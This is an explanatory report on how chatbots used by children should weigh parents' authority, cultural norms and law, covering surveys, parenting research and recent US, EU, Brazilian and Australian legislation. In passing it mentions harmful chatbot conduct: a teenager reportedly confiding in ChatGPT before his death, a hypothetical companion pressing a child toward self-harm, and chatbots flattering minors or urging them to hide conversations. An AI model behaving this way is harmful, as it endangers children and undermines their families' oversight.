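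This was an unusual group of parents. Nine had graduate degrees, seven had household incomes of at least $150,000, and two did research on AI or its ethics. The product didn't exist, so none had seen it in use. Oh and colleagues also showed them two storyboards based on known risks, which may have made some of them more worried. The study is better evidence of the range of things parents might want than of how many want each one.

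### What young people would keep private

The 11 young people in the Character.AI study supplied the conversations, but researchers asked only adults to interpret them. Young people who volunteered their chats probably also had less to hide than those who didn't.

Yu and colleagues recount a 2014 study in which Lorrie Cranor and her colleagues found that parents and teenagers both thought teenagers needed privacy. But the parents believed they should be able to check anything digital, while the teenagers strongly defended the privacy of their text messages. A long talk with a companion app is a lot like an exchange of texts, so many teenagers would probably want to keep that private too.

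Children have also complained about software that watches them. In a 2018 study of children's reviews of parental-control apps, 76% of the reviews gave one star, and some children said the apps had damaged their relationship with their parents. Children who like the apps presumably write few reviews, so dislike is probably less common than that figure suggests. One expert in the companion study predicted that no young person would willingly use a platform that logged every conversation for parents.

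Teenagers who want privacy may still want help with a serious problem. Research reviewed by Yu and colleagues suggests that young people may prefer AI for expressing themselves or getting relationship advice, but still rely on people when they have suicidal thoughts. If so, many teenagers might accept an alert in a crisis but object to a weekly list of topics, a view closer to the experts' than to the parents'.

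Young people and parents may want different kinds of answers from chatbots, as well as different amounts of privacy. Fourteen of the parents who rewrote a chatbot's answers wanted it to ask what the child meant. Estonian students who used a learning app complained that it asked too many questions.

The findings on warmth are mixed. Adults in the companion study wanted AI to keep some emotional distance, and parents in the pretend-play study feared attachment. Yet in Kim and colleagues' experiment, parents choosing for their own child mostly preferred the chatbot that claimed to care, as the young people did. Parents may dislike the idea of an affectionate machine but still choose the kinder reply when comparing two.

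Much less is known about what younger children would share. *Characterizing LLM-Based Family Education through the Lens of Activity Theory* (Luo, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 53 studies of AI in family learning. Children aged five to eight were the most studied age group, but in some of those studies researchers spoke only to parents. The review found a recurring conflict between children's privacy and parents' oversight, and little evidence about how families settle it.

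Two systems in the review show how the conflict arises. One is a journal in which autistic adolescents record experiences that caregivers or professionals may later interpret. The other helps children name their feelings and turns what they say into material for a talk with their parents. Luo and colleagues propose letting children preview what the system will share and having parents explain why they want to see it. Even a six-year-old could manage a simple version, in which a toy asks, "Shall I tell Mum about this?"

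They also suggest treating family rules as agreements that parents and children can revise. A 12-year-old might agree to stop using the chatbot at a set time each night and, when she turns 13, ask to renegotiate who can see her questions. Researchers could then record which objections changed a rule. Most studies so far have recorded the rules families say they want, and few have observed how families follow them in practice.

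### How much parents know

Many parents would be setting rules for AI tools they don't know their child uses. According to Driscoll and colleagues, Common Sense Media found in 2024 that 64% of parents didn't know their teenager had used generative AI. The gap was smaller in Pew's autumn 2025 survey, where 64% of teenagers said they used AI and 51% of parents said their teenager did.

The Pew figures don't show directly how many parents are unaware that their teenager uses chatbots. If each parent answered about one of the teenagers surveyed, and every parent who said yes was right, 13% of families would have a teenager who used chatbots without the parent knowing. That is about a fifth of the families in which a teenager used them. The share would be higher if some parents wrongly said yes, and could in theory reach about three-quarters. It is probably nearer a fifth, because a parent who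 says yes has usually seen the child use a chatbot. Parents may have become better informed since 2024, or the two surveys may have asked about different things.

The interview studies relied on parents' accounts of how their children used AI, so they can't show how much parents know about what their children ask. Parents who volunteer for a long interview about chatbots probably know more than most other parents.

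### Who should choose the values

None of the three interview studies asked people whether parents, communities, developers or children should decide an AI's values, but their answers suggest that many parents want a mixture. Seven of the 10 parents in the pretend-play study expected strong safeguards to be built in, and most wanted controls of their own as well. These answers fit fixed limits with adjustable defaults better than complete control by either parents or companies.

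One study in the review by Luo and colleagues, in which families discussed gender bias in AI-generated content, comes closer to contested values. The reviewers list pluralism among its findings, which suggests that families saw a place for more than one view. They group it with studies of people's judgements and preferences, and caution that such studies don't show that anyone learned anything, so it can't establish whether the discussions changed anyone's beliefs about gender.

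A good survey would ask parents and children separately who should decide what an AI teaches, one subject at a time. A father might want to decide what an AI tells his son about religion but let the developer decide what it says about white lies, and his son might disagree with him on both. The survey should also ask about other people's children, since parents who want to set a chatbot to teach their own faith may not want their neighbors to set one to teach that this faith is false. It would also need to reach well beyond the United States, because answers from American volunteers can't show developers what families in Lagos or Seoul would choose.

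## How family authority differs across cultures, and whether AI should follow it

In surveys from 2017 and 2018, 58% of Nigerian adults named obedience among the most important qualities for children to learn at home, compared with 5% of South Korean adults. A developer might therefore wonder whether its chatbot should encourage children to defer to their parents more in Lagos than in Seoul.

### What adults want children to learn

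These figures come from the World Values Survey, which let people choose up to five answers. King's College London's *Parenting priorities* (2023) compares the answers from 24 countries. The table shows six of those countries. It also shows the share of adults who agreed, in a separate question, that adult children have a duty to provide long-term care for their parents.

| Country and year | Obedience | Independence | Religious faith | Duty to care for parents |
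|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria, 2017–18 | 58% | 31% | 73% | 94% |
| Egypt, 2018 | 56% | 14% | 82% | 98% |
| Philippines, 2019 | 33% | 54% | 53% | 83% |
| United States, 2017 | 21% | 56% | 32% | 40% |
| China, 2018 | 6% | 79% | 1% | 98% |
| Japan, 2019 | 3% | 60% | 4% | 26% |

China is hard to place on a scale from personal freedom to family duty. Among Chinese adults, 79% chose independence and few chose obedience, yet 98% thought children should care for ageing parents. At least 77% must therefore have both chosen independence and supported this duty.

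The question measures priorities, so a low figure for obedience doesn't mean that parents tolerate disobedience. A mother who picks good manners, hard work, responsibility, thrift and independence has used all five of her choices, even if she expects strict obedience. "Independence" is also vague. One parent may take it to mean doing homework without reminders, while another may take it to mean choosing one's own religion. Many respondents presumably had no children at home.

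People's answers can also change within their lifetimes. In Britain, the share choosing obedience fell from a peak of 50% in 1998 to 11% in 2022. Among people born in 1944 or earlier, it fell from 56% in 1999 to 24% about two decades later. A chatbot that matched British opinion in 1998 would now sound strict even to many older people.

### Growing up without growing apart

The Turkish psychologist Çiğdem Kağıtçıbaşı offered an explanation for combinations like China's. In *The Autonomous-Relational Self* (1996), she argued that psychologists had confused agency, which is whether a person acts on her own decisions or somebody else's, with interpersonal distance, which is how close she is to other people. The two are separate, so a woman can run her own life and still phone her mother every day, and a boy can obey a father he hardly knows.

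Her model of family change describes how families come to combine the two. On a small farm in a country without pensions, parents need their children's work now and their support later. A son who goes his own way threatens the whole household, so his parents raise him to obey. In the pattern psychologists associate with the Western middle class, the generations don't rely on each other for money, and parents raise children to be separate as well as self-reliant.

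Kağıtçıbaşı expected many families to leave the farming pattern without adopting the Western one as their societies grew richer. When parents move to a city and have wages and savings, they depend less on their son's income, and he has to make decisions for himself to do well at school and at work. They can give him more freedom and still want him close. She thought this combination met two basic human needs, agency and relatedness.

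The Chinese figures only partly fit her model, which predicts that material dependence will weaken while emotional closeness lasts. Long-term care is material help, and almost everyone in China still considered it a duty. Obedience may fade sooner than other family obligations.

The model does help identify a mistake a chatbot could easily make. Suppose a 17-year-old in Izmir wants to study in Ankara but hates the thought of leaving her widowed mother alone. "Put yourself first" would be poor advice, because she wants both to make her own decision and to stay close to her mother. A useful reply might help her plan visits or find out whether an aunt could move in. That reply would be hard to score in the audit that rated chatbots' advice from collectivist to individualist, because the audit treated family obligation and personal choice as opposites.

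### Training or control

Researchers found that European American children with authoritarian parents, who demand obedience without much warmth or discussion, tended to do badly at school. But in a study of high-school students, Asian Americans rated their parents as the most authoritarian of any group and also had the highest grades. The psychologist Ruth Chao set out to explain this puzzle.

Chao (1994) argued in *Beyond Parental Control and Authoritarian Parenting Style* that the standard categories of parenting misdescribed Chinese families. Chinese parents have the idea of *chiao shun*, or training, and the word *guan*, which literally means "to govern" but can also mean "to care for" or "to love". A mother who trains her child sets firm standards, stays close by and gives up much of her own time. American ideas about authoritarian parenting have different roots, including a religious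 belief that parents must break a sinful child's will. A hostile mother and a devoted one could therefore both say that they don't let a child question their decisions.

Chao tested this with 50 Chinese immigrant mothers, mostly from Taipei, and 50 European American mothers, all with children aged two to five at preschools around Los Angeles. The Chinese mothers scored much higher on parental control (24.0 against 15.2), but the groups scored almost the same (63.3 and 62.9) on a scale that covered affection, reasoning with the child and encouraging independence. The Chinese mothers also agreed more strongly with statements about training, even after Chao controlled for education and scores on the usual measures of parenting style.

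The study gives good reason not to mistake strictness for coldness. It offers much weaker evidence that training explains Chinese children's success at school, because Chao asked about mothers' beliefs and didn't measure how their children did. All the mothers were upper middle class. The parenting style scales were also unreliable, especially among the European Americans, whose answers to questions on the same scale were not very consistent.

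Later research has also linked *guan* to benefits outside Chinese families. *Asian "Guan" Parenting and Life Satisfaction Among Adolescents in Malaysia* cites a study in Hong Kong, Pakistan and the United States in which more *guan* predicted higher self-esteem and life satisfaction. One possible reason, according to *Parental responsiveness, demandingness, and emotional eating among Chinese college students*, is that children of strict parents may still feel loved.

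But Chao's argument doesn't justify everything a parent might call training. *How parents leverage guilt and pride* describes a comparison of European American and Hong Kong Chinese families. In both groups, children whose parents used more guilt felt more rejected, though the link was weaker in Hong Kong. In *A Longitudinal Study of Parental Solicitation, Rule-Setting, and Psychological Control*, Selçuk, Buchanan and colleagues (2026) followed 1,215 adolescents in eight countries from age 13 to 16. Those who reported more psychological control, such as guilt or the withdrawal of love, came to see their parents as more overcontrolling, and adolescents who felt overcontrolled later told their parents less.

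Suppose a 13-year-old complains to a chatbot that her mother checks her homework every night and compares her marks with her cousin's. If the chatbot calls the mother controlling, it may misread her in the way Chao described. It would also be guessing if it assumed from the girl's surname that this is how Chinese mothers show love. It could ask what the mother does when the work is hard and how the girl feels when they finish.

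### What teenagers think parents may decide

Young people also have opinions about how far their parents' authority extends. Judith Smetana, a psychologist at the University of Rochester, studies these opinions by dividing issues into four kinds.

| Kind of matter | What it concerns | An example |
|---|---|---|
| Moral | Other people's welfare and rights | Hitting a brother |
| Conventional | Shared customs that could have been different | What to call an uncle |
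| Prudential | The child's own safety and health | Taking illegal drugs |
| Personal | Preferences with no right or wrong answer | Which music to play |

American parents and teenagers broadly agree that parents may make rules about moral, conventional and prudential matters, and that teenagers should have some control over personal ones, according to a summary in *High school and university students' reasoning about decision-making autonomy* (Kuyel and Acar, 2025). Teenagers who accept that parents may make a rule may still break it, according to Smetana's research summary from the University of Rochester. Families argue most about matters that fall into more than one of these categories. A boy may consider his long hair personal, while his father thinks it breaks a custom.

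Teenagers outside the United States also think some personal matters are theirs to decide. Kuyel and Acar cite studies that found conflicts over personal matters in China, Japan, India, Brazil, Iran and Turkey, and among young Arab refugees in Jordan. Villalobos Solis (2016) notes that young people from many backgrounds keep control of at least some of their behaviour, but that how much they control and the age at which that control grows depend on culture. Smetana (2014) cites evidence that young Chinese children think they should obey a mother who explicitly forbids a personal choice. According to *Parental Autonomy Granting and School Functioning among Chinese Adolescents*, Chinese teenagers also expect to gain autonomy later than American teenagers.

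Darling, Cumsille and Peña‐Alampay (2005), in *Rules, legitimacy of parental authority, and obligation to obey*, compared young people in Chile, the Philippines and the United States. In all three countries, older respondents thought parents could legitimately control fewer issues and felt less obliged to obey. A later study in Chile, *Individual differences in adolescents' beliefs about the legitimacy of parental authority*, followed 568 adolescents for four years and found that these beliefs weakened fastest in early adolescence, especially about personal matters.

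*Chilean Adolescents' and Parents' Views on Autonomy Development* (Martínez, Pérez and Cumsille, 2014) reports that Chilean adolescents were less likely than Filipino or American adolescents to think that parents had legitimate authority over particular areas of their lives, and less likely to feel obliged to obey. The paper describes Chile as a country that rejected authoritarian values after democracy returned in 1990 but remained strongly attached to the family. A developer who assumed that Latin American teenagers are more deferential than American ones would adjust a Chilean chatbot in the wrong direction.

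### Differences within a country

Chilean teenagers also disagree with each other. *Chilean adolescents' beliefs about the legitimacy of parental authority* reports three patterns of belief in a sample of 3,425. One group accepted parents' control over most matters and was relatively likely to accept it even over personal ones. A second treated safety as a separate case. A third denied that parents had legitimate authority over any of the issues.

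Social class explains part of the variation in family authority. Martínez and colleagues cite surveys in which poorer Chilean adolescents accepted parental control in more areas than better-off ones did, and a Brazilian study that found a similar difference. They also cite research suggesting that strict limits may suit families in dangerous neighbourhoods. A chatbot told about a six o'clock curfew should therefore find out whether the neighbourhood is dangerous after six before calling the rule excessive.

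In Turkey, students at secular and religious schools differ widely on whether a young adult may go against a mother's wishes. Kuyel and Acar asked 138 students, with an average age of almost 20, about imaginary conflicts in which a young adult wanted to marry a non-Muslim or get a tattoo and the mother objected. The students rated the young adult's decision from 1 (not OK) to 3 (OK). The average rating was 2.05 among students at a secular high school and 1.24 among those at a religious one. A chatbot that adjusted its answers for "Turkey" would have to match one group's views or take a middle position that suits neither.

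Migration makes a country an even worse guide to what families expect. Chao's two groups of mothers lived in the same metropolitan area, so a chatbot that went by location would treat them alike despite their very different scores on parental control. Going by ancestry wouldn't work either, because a daughter who starts school in Los Angeles may soon have expectations that differ from her mother's. Martínez and colleagues point out that when a society changes, young people take up new expectations easily, while their parents may hold old and new ones together. Something similar probably happens when a family moves, so the mother and daughter could both describe their culture accurately and still disagree about what it requires.

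### What a child owes

Of the two main treaties on children's rights, the Convention on the Rights of the Child does not list duties for children, but the African Charter on the Rights and Welfare of the Child, which African governments adopted in 1990, does. Under article 31, a child has a duty, subject to age and ability, to work for the cohesion of the family, "to respect his parents, superiors and elders at all times", and to help them in case of need. The article also lists duties to the community, the country and African unity.

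The treaties are closer on parents' authority. Article 9 of the Charter gives children freedom of thought, conscience and religion, and asks parents to guide them in a way that takes account of their evolving capacities, an idea also found in article 5 of the Convention. But the Charter also recognizes that children can have duties to their families.

Applying article 31 would change some of a chatbot's answers. Suppose a 14-year-old in Accra asks whether she has to look after her sick grandmother at weekends. A chatbot designed to consider only her rights might talk about rest, play and schoolwork. If it also applied article 31, it would say that she may owe her grandmother some help, and then ask how much is reasonable at her age and who else could share the work. Many families outside Africa would also prefer the second answer.

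The Charter limits the authority of custom. Children have a duty to respect their parents, but not to obey them in everything, and the duties in article 31 are subject to limits elsewhere in the Charter. Under article 1, governments should discourage any custom or religious practice inconsistent with the Charter, and article 21 prohibits child marriage. So even governments that wanted a treaty to reflect African traditions thought some traditions should be discouraged or prohibited. Like the Convention, the Charter doesn't bind companies.

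### The case for following local norms

People who think AI should adapt its advice to local norms can point to practical consequences. A 15-year-old in Cairo who tells her grandmother that she is "setting a boundary" may cause much more offence than a girl in Oslo would, and she still has to eat dinner with her grandmother that evening. Advice that ignores this is bad, even if the principle behind it is sound.

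Critics of a uniform answer can add that it also reflects a particular culture's values. If a few companies' chatbots advise children everywhere and tend to favour personal choice, they may move many societies towards it without anybody having decided that they should. Chao's work shows how researchers using one culture's categories misunderstood families in another, and a chatbot's developers could make the same mistake on a much larger scale.

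Some rules also have authority only because people share them. Whether a boy should call his aunt by her first name, for example, depends only on local custom. A chatbot that told a Korean boy to follow Swedish practice would be wrong, and he would look rude if he followed its advice.

These arguments show that a chatbot needs to know about local norms, but not that it should endorse them. It can usefully tell a child that their parents may find something disrespectful and that many people around them would agree. It would need a further reason to conclude that the child should give in, because that is a judgement.

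### Why local acceptance isn't enough

In the survey, 38% of respondents in Nigeria rated parents beating children as justifiable, 25% rated it as not justifiable, and 36% answered in the middle of the scale. A chatbot that took its ethics from these answers would have to tell a beaten child in Lagos that opinion is divided. Hardly anyone who wants AI to follow local values wants that. But if they make an exception for beatings, they accept that a practice can be common and still be wrong, so other common practices may be wrong too.

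People may also go along with a practice they think is wrong. Kuyel and Acar's study included an especially forceful objection. In Turkish culture, a mother gains rights over her child by raising him, and he owes her a lifelong debt. She can release him from it, or she can declare her rights *haram*, which implies that he has failed her and may face God's punishment. Students were less willing to support the young adult's decision when the imaginary mother threatened to do this than when she only gave advice (1.53 against 1.86), yet they found the threat much less acceptable than the advice (1.55 against 2.39). Someone who looked only at whether young people gave in would conclude that they accepted the mother's authority, when many of them probably felt she was abusing it.

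Local norms can also demand more of some children than of others. When the mother in the marriage story was caring and only gave advice, male students supported a son's decision more than female students supported a daughter's (2.25 versus 1.68). This is partly because tradition allows Muslim men to marry Christians and Jews but forbids Muslim women to marry outside the faith. A chatbot that followed the norm would give a brother and sister different advice about the same choice, and the sister could reasonably object to a software company enforcing the rule against her.

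Smetana's categories offer a compromise that works well for easy cases. A chatbot could follow local custom on conventional matters, such as what to call an aunt, and apply the same standards everywhere on moral ones, such as beatings. But the secular students in Turkey were far more likely than the religious ones to treat a disputed decision as personal, while the religious students more often saw it as subject to custom and a mother's authority. The categories explain what the two groups disagree about, but someone still has to decide which group is right.

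Even a developer who wanted to follow local norms would find that a country says little about a particular family. Suppose the developer picks one Nigerian and one American at random from the people who answered the survey. The chance that they gave the same answer about obedience is

(0.58 × 0.21) + (0.42 × 0.79) ≈ 0.45

In another 9% of pairs, the American chose obedience and the Nigerian didn't. Assuming that the Nigerian cared more about obedience would be right for only 46% of pairs, even though the shares choosing it in the two countries differ by 37 percentage points. A single yes-or-no question exaggerates how alike people are, since two people who both leave out obedience may still expect very different amounts of it. But a more detailed question would also reveal more variety within each country. In the World Values Survey's Ethiopian file for 2020, 634 people chose obedience and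 596 didn't. These are raw counts, not population estimates, but they give a developer little basis for an Ethiopian default.

An AI that follows local norms might also make them harder to change. British opinion on obedience shifted partly because people who disagreed with their neighbours raised their children differently. If every British child in 1998 had confided in a chatbot that repeated the most popular view, some might have heard less about the alternatives. Nobody can measure this effect yet. Supporters of local answers have the same worry about a uniform chatbot, except that they fear it would import a foreign opinion instead of preserving the society's current majority opinion.

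### A career her parents have chosen

A 16-year-old lives in Manchester, where her family moved from Lagos when she was nine. Her parents have decided that she will be a pharmacist, but she wants to be an illustrator. She has to choose her A-level subjects by Friday, and she asks a chatbot what to do.

All four of Smetana's categories could apply to a daughter choosing between illustration and pharmacy. What she enjoys is personal, and whether she could live on an illustrator's income is prudential. Her parents may think that a good daughter follows their guidance, which is a matter of convention. If they have borrowed money for her education because she promised to study pharmacy, she may also have a moral obligation to them. Martínez and colleagues interviewed a Chilean student who faced a milder version of this problem. Advisers at the student's technical school steered pupils towards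 particular tracks, and the student wondered, "what do I want for my future?"

A chatbot with a uniform design would give the same answer to every 16-year-old who disagrees with her parents about her career. It might say, "You'll be the one doing this job, so in the end it should be your decision. Tell your parents what you want and why." This treats a girl in the United Kingdom and her cousin in Lagos as equally entitled to an opinion about their own lives, and outsiders can easily check that the chatbot does so. But the answer ignores what might happen to a girl who refuses her parents' choice, and whether she wants their approval. That wish is common in both countries. In the World Values Survey, 98% of Nigerians and 79% of people in the United Kingdom agreed that making their parents proud had been one of their main goals in life, according to King's College London. A uniform design could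 avoid much of this problem by asking everyone the same questions first and basing its advice on their answers.

A chatbot that followed national norms would answer her as if her parents expected little obedience, because she was in Manchester, and that may be badly wrong. If she mentioned that she came from Nigeria, it might advise her to trust her parents instead, though she has spent almost half her life in England. Her cousin would get the same advice, even if the cousin's parents were among the 42% of Nigerians who didn't choose obedience. But the country she lives in does matter for practical facts, such as which subjects a pharmacy course requires, what a degree costs and how easily she could change her mind later.

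In a family-set design, her parents might have written, "We've agreed that she will study pharmacy. Please encourage her." The chatbot wouldn't have to guess what her parents wanted. It might also be able to tell her things she didn't know, such as that they have been saving for her degree since she was small. But its instructions would come from only one side of the argument. "We've agreed" may mean only that the parents agreed with each other. If their daughter can't see the instruction, she will probably mistake the encouragement for an independent opinion, and she may choose her subjects because of it.

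The three designs are most useful when each does a limited job. A uniform rule should guarantee that she hears about her options and can see anything her parents have told the chatbot. Her country should supply the facts about courses and costs. Her parents could explain their hopes and circumstances, and she could add her own, but neither side should be able to dictate the chatbot's conclusion. A reply on these lines might be:

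"You may not have to settle this by Friday. Chemistry, biology and art could keep both pharmacy and illustration open, but it would be worth checking what the courses you like require. Your parents wrote that they've been saving for your degree for years. What do you think worries them most about illustration?"

This reply gives her time and treats her parents as people with reasons. It also allows for what Kağıtçıbaşı described, a daughter who makes her own choice and stays close to her family. It would be the wrong reply if she feared her parents would hurt her or send her abroad for refusing.

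Her parents could still rightly object that they had settled the matter and that the chatbot reopened it by mentioning art. The African Charter supports their claim to their daughter's respect, and perhaps to her help when they are old, but it doesn't say that she owes them a career in pharmacy. She is also 16 and may be doing the job for 40 years. If she were nine and said she wanted to draw for a living, her parents could keep their plan, she could keep drawing, and the chatbot would have no reason to raise the subject.

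## How the law divides authority between parents, companies and the state

Hardly any law governs whose side a chatbot takes if the girl in Manchester argues with her parents about studying art. Laws on children and AI mostly decide whether a child may use a product, who may read the conversations, what the company must prevent and how long it may keep what a child has said. They affect children's values indirectly, for example by letting a parent read every message and answer the chatbot's opinions with her own, or by banning companions and, with them, the opinions they express.

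### Bans that parents can't lift

The GUARD Act, in the version now before the U.S. Congress, would bar everyone under 18 from AI companions. Companies would have to freeze existing companion accounts until users proved they were adults, and a typed-in birth date wouldn't count as proof. Each violation could cost a company up to $250,000. The bill gives parents no way to consent, so a mother who thinks a companion helps her lonely 17-year-old couldn't allow it.

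The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously on 30 April 2026, and it has been on the Senate's calendar since 11 May. The full Senate doesn't appear to have voted on it by the start of December. Bills lapse when a Congress ends, so if this one hasn't passed by early January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will control both chambers in the next Congress but that their AI policy is still unclear.

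People disagree about how much the ban would cover. It applies to a chatbot that simulates a continuing relationship or an emotional interaction, if the chatbot also shows lasting affection, takes part in conversations where the user reveals feelings, or keeps up a character and presents itself as a sentient being, a fictional character or a "social entity". In *AI Is Not Social Media. New Child Safety Laws Should Reflect That*, Hinduja (2026) argues that an ordinary assistant would count as a companion as soon as a teenager typed that she'd had a bad day, and that any assistant with a name would count too. A name alone probably wouldn't be enough, because the chatbot also has to present itself as a being or character. The bad day is a better example, because OpenAI might be breaking the law if ChatGPT answered her kindly. The company could respond by making ChatGPT colder towards teenagers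 or by shutting them out.

Hinduja also doubts that a ban on companions would have saved Adam Raine, who reportedly began by asking ChatGPT about homework and came to confide in it over several months. He expects that some teenagers who are barred from companions will run models on their own devices or use foreign services without safeguards.

The Ethics and Public Policy Center, a conservative think tank, has drafted a similar ban for state legislatures. EPPC's *Model Legislation* calls it "a near impossible task" for parents to find and close every point where a child could reach a companion, and would make companies do it instead. Many parents would be grateful, but the ban would also overrule parents who had thought about it and decided to let their children use companions. That is a problem for anyone who believes parents should decide.

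California has already enacted a narrower ban. SB 867, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2026, bars companies for four years from making or selling toys with chatbots for children under 16, according to Mondaq's *California Signs Nation-Leading AI Chatbot And Social Media Laws*. The ban applies to companies even if a parent gives permission, but parents can still give their children a phone with a chatbot on it.

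### Consent and oversight

The CHATBOT Act would give parents much of the power that the GUARD Act would deny them. As introduced in April, the U.S. Congress' *CHATBOT Act* (2026) would let children under 13 use a chatbot only through a family account. A teenager could have an ordinary account if a parent consented, and the parent could later withdraw consent and have the account shut down. With a family account, a parent could:

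- limit the child's time and turn off rewards, notifications and purchases;
- decide how long the chatbot may draw on what the child has told it;
- read a full record of the child's conversations, with tools for analysing it;
- get an alert when the child tries to get round the settings.

None of this would let a parent choose the values in the chatbot's answers. The control over memory comes closest. With it, a father could make the chatbot forget after a day that his daughter had complained about him, yet he could still read the complaint himself.

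The bill requires consent from only one parent and gives that parent the right to withdraw it. If a Hindu mother agrees and an atheist father objects, he has no clear way to close the account. The bill also exempts products limited to education, so it might not cover a tutor such as Khanmigo but would cover ChatGPT, even when ChatGPT is helping with the same algebra.

The Senate Commerce Committee approved an amended version by voice vote on 5 August. In the committee's *Commerce Committee Advances Kids Online Safety Legislation*, Ted Cruz, the chairman and the bill's main sponsor, said the bill would also require companies to make reasonable efforts to stop chatbots from showing minors obscene material or facilitating suicidal thoughts. On the same day the committee approved the Youth AI Privacy Act, which would by default bar chatbots from keeping a minor's personal information for more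 than 30 days. Parents could extend that period, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Commerce Advances Kids' Online Safety Bills* (2026). Neither bill appears to have become law by December.

European law also relies on parental consent. Under Article 8 of the General Data Protection Regulation, a company that relies on consent to process a child's data needs a parent's authorisation until the child is 16, unless the country has set a lower age, which can't be below 13. Belgium chose 13. Germany kept 16, so a 14-year-old there can't give this consent alone, although she may choose her own religion. The regulation's preamble says that children shouldn't need a parent's consent for counselling services offered directly to them. That would help a girl who needs advice about a problem with her father, but a general chatbot probably doesn't count as a counselling service.

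Brazil's Law 15.211, in force since March 2026, covers digital products that children are likely to use, even if companies designed them for adults. Companies must give parents tools such as purchase limits and a report of the total time a child spends using the product. A mother could see how long her son had talked to a chatbot without seeing what he asked. The law's principles include the child's autonomy and progressive development, which brings it closer to the Convention on the Rights of the Child than the American bills are.

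### The dispute over the CHATBOT Act

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, objects that the CHATBOT Act would have Congress choose one way to raise teenagers. Mullin (2026), in *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family*, observes that some families closely supervise their children's use of chatbots and others set only general rules. The bill would require every company it covers to build the same monitoring system for an eight-year-old and a high-school senior. A 17-year-old can borrow a library book or search Google without his parents' permission, and EFF thinks he shouldn't need it to ask a chatbot the same question. It also warns that stored conversations would attract hackers, identity thieves and people looking for evidence in lawsuits.

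The charge is partly right. Parents of teenagers wouldn't have to open a family account, and those who did could loosen the settings and leave the transcripts unread, so the bill would mostly let parents be permissive if they wanted. But the parents of a ten-year-old couldn't just agree to an ordinary account. And if a teenager's parent consented without opening a family account, the company would have to lock settings such as time limits at their most protective level. The bill doesn't define the most protective time limit, which taken literally would be no time at all.

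The bill would also make it harder for a father with a family account to promise his daughter that her conversations are private, because she would know he could read them whenever he got worried. The rules for family accounts don't require the company to tell her when he does.

The sponsors' main argument is that companies would otherwise decide. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz, Schatz's CHATBOT Act Advances to the Senate Floor* says the bill would put "parents, not Big Tech, in charge". Senator John Curtis, a co-sponsor, spoke of empowering parents "without leaving them on their own", according to his office. This argument doesn't answer EFF's point about the 17-year-old. It is a better reply to EFF's suggestion that parents who want such accounts should choose services that offer them, because parents can't choose a control that no popular chatbot has.

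The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, says that companies have supplied parental tools since the early internet without regulators requiring them to. But OpenAI released its parental controls only after the Raine family sued it, so legal pressure may well have contributed to that decision.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, takes a position between those of EFF and the sponsors. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) opposes banning chatbots for minors and argues that parental tools are much better suited to the differences between families and children. Ambrose considers the CHATBOT Act flawed but supports its provisions letting parents set time limits, adjust privacy settings and turn off rewards and notifications.

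This case for tools is convincing where parents are attentive, but a tool does nothing for a child whose parents never open it or don't know the child uses chatbots. The CHATBOT Act deals with part of that problem by setting protective defaults and requiring a parent's consent before a teenager can start. Teenagers whose parents ignore the request would lose access, including those who most need somebody to talk to.

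### Duties on companies

California placed its first chatbot duties on companies. SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires companion chatbots to disclose that they are artificial when users might be misled, to follow a protocol for users with suicidal thoughts, and to keep sexually explicit material from users known to be minors. Hours after signing a chatbot law in 2025, Governor Newsom vetoed a bill that would have kept chatbots from minors unless companies could ensure that the chatbots wouldn't encourage self-harm or have sexual conversations, according to CBS News' *Newsom signs new laws to protect kids from social media*.

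In September 2026 he signed SB 1119, called Adam's Law after Adam Raine, which replaces the earlier rules for minors. According to National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements*, a child's chatbot must by default have lasting memory and push notifications turned off, and must limit use to one hour at a time and two hours a day. Separate provisions on memory apply from age 16. Only a parent with a linked account may change the defaults. Companies must also let parents shut off access for a child under 16, but the law doesn't require that control for older teenagers, a small concession to the idea that a child's growing capacity should count.

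The law mainly deals with safety and overuse, and lets the developer decide which moral values the chatbot conveys. The one exception is the limit on memory, which keeps a chatbot from adapting for years to a child's passing doubts.

Maria Raine, Adam's mother, said that "so many of us parents did not understand the dangers" when he began using AI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026). Parents can't judge a product they don't understand, which is a good reason not to rely on their consent alone. OpenAI publicly supported the bill.

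Australia's codes for AI companions, in force since March 2026, give parents almost no role. Industry groups drafted them, and the eSafety Commissioner, the country's online safety regulator, registered them. Companion services must keep children away from sexual conversations and from material that encourages suicide, self-harm or disordered eating. A parent who thinks a 16-year-old is ready for sexual role play can't approve it. The limits don't cover religion or politics, so they are much like the fixed limits that people with very different beliefs might accept.

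The European Union's AI Act bans AI that exploits a person's age to distort their behaviour in a way likely to cause significant harm. A companion that pressed a 12-year-old to starve herself might break this rule. One that gradually persuaded her that her parents' religion was foolish probably wouldn't, because to find a violation, a regulator would have to treat losing a faith as a significant harm.

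### Rules about what a chatbot may say

New York has gone further by regulating what chatbots say to minors. Under S9051B, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 28 October 2026, a chatbot talking to a minor may not flatter the user, suggest a personal or professional relationship, act as an authority figure or present opinions as its own, even when the minor asks for them. Legal 500's *New York Enacts AI Chatbot Safeguards For Minors* (2026) adds that the law covers general chatbots as well as products sold as companions. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

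A developer could obey the rule on opinions without making its chatbot neutral. Suppose a child asks whether she has to believe in her parents' religion, and the chatbot answers, "I think that's up to you." That is an opinion. Dropping "I think" might make the answer legal, because the chatbot would no longer be presenting it as its own view, but the answer would still teach her that belief is a matter of individual conscience, and she may even trust it more.

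The ban on authority figures could also affect religious apps. It seems to cover an app in which AI speaks as Jesus to a 15-year-old, even if her parents chose the app. Neither Legal 500 nor Associated Press' *New York Enacts Ban on 'Unsafe' Chatbot Behavior With Kids* (2026) mentions a way for parents to waive the restrictions. An assistant that explained what Catholics believe would be safer under the ban than one that played a priest. This distinction is close to Swift's between introducing a child to a religion and recruiting her.

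New York's law is narrower on secrets than the standard OpenAI proposed in Europe. It prohibits a chatbot from encouraging a minor to hide their conversations or to avoid help from appropriate adults, but it doesn't clearly prevent one from advising a gay 15-year-old to wait before coming out to his father.

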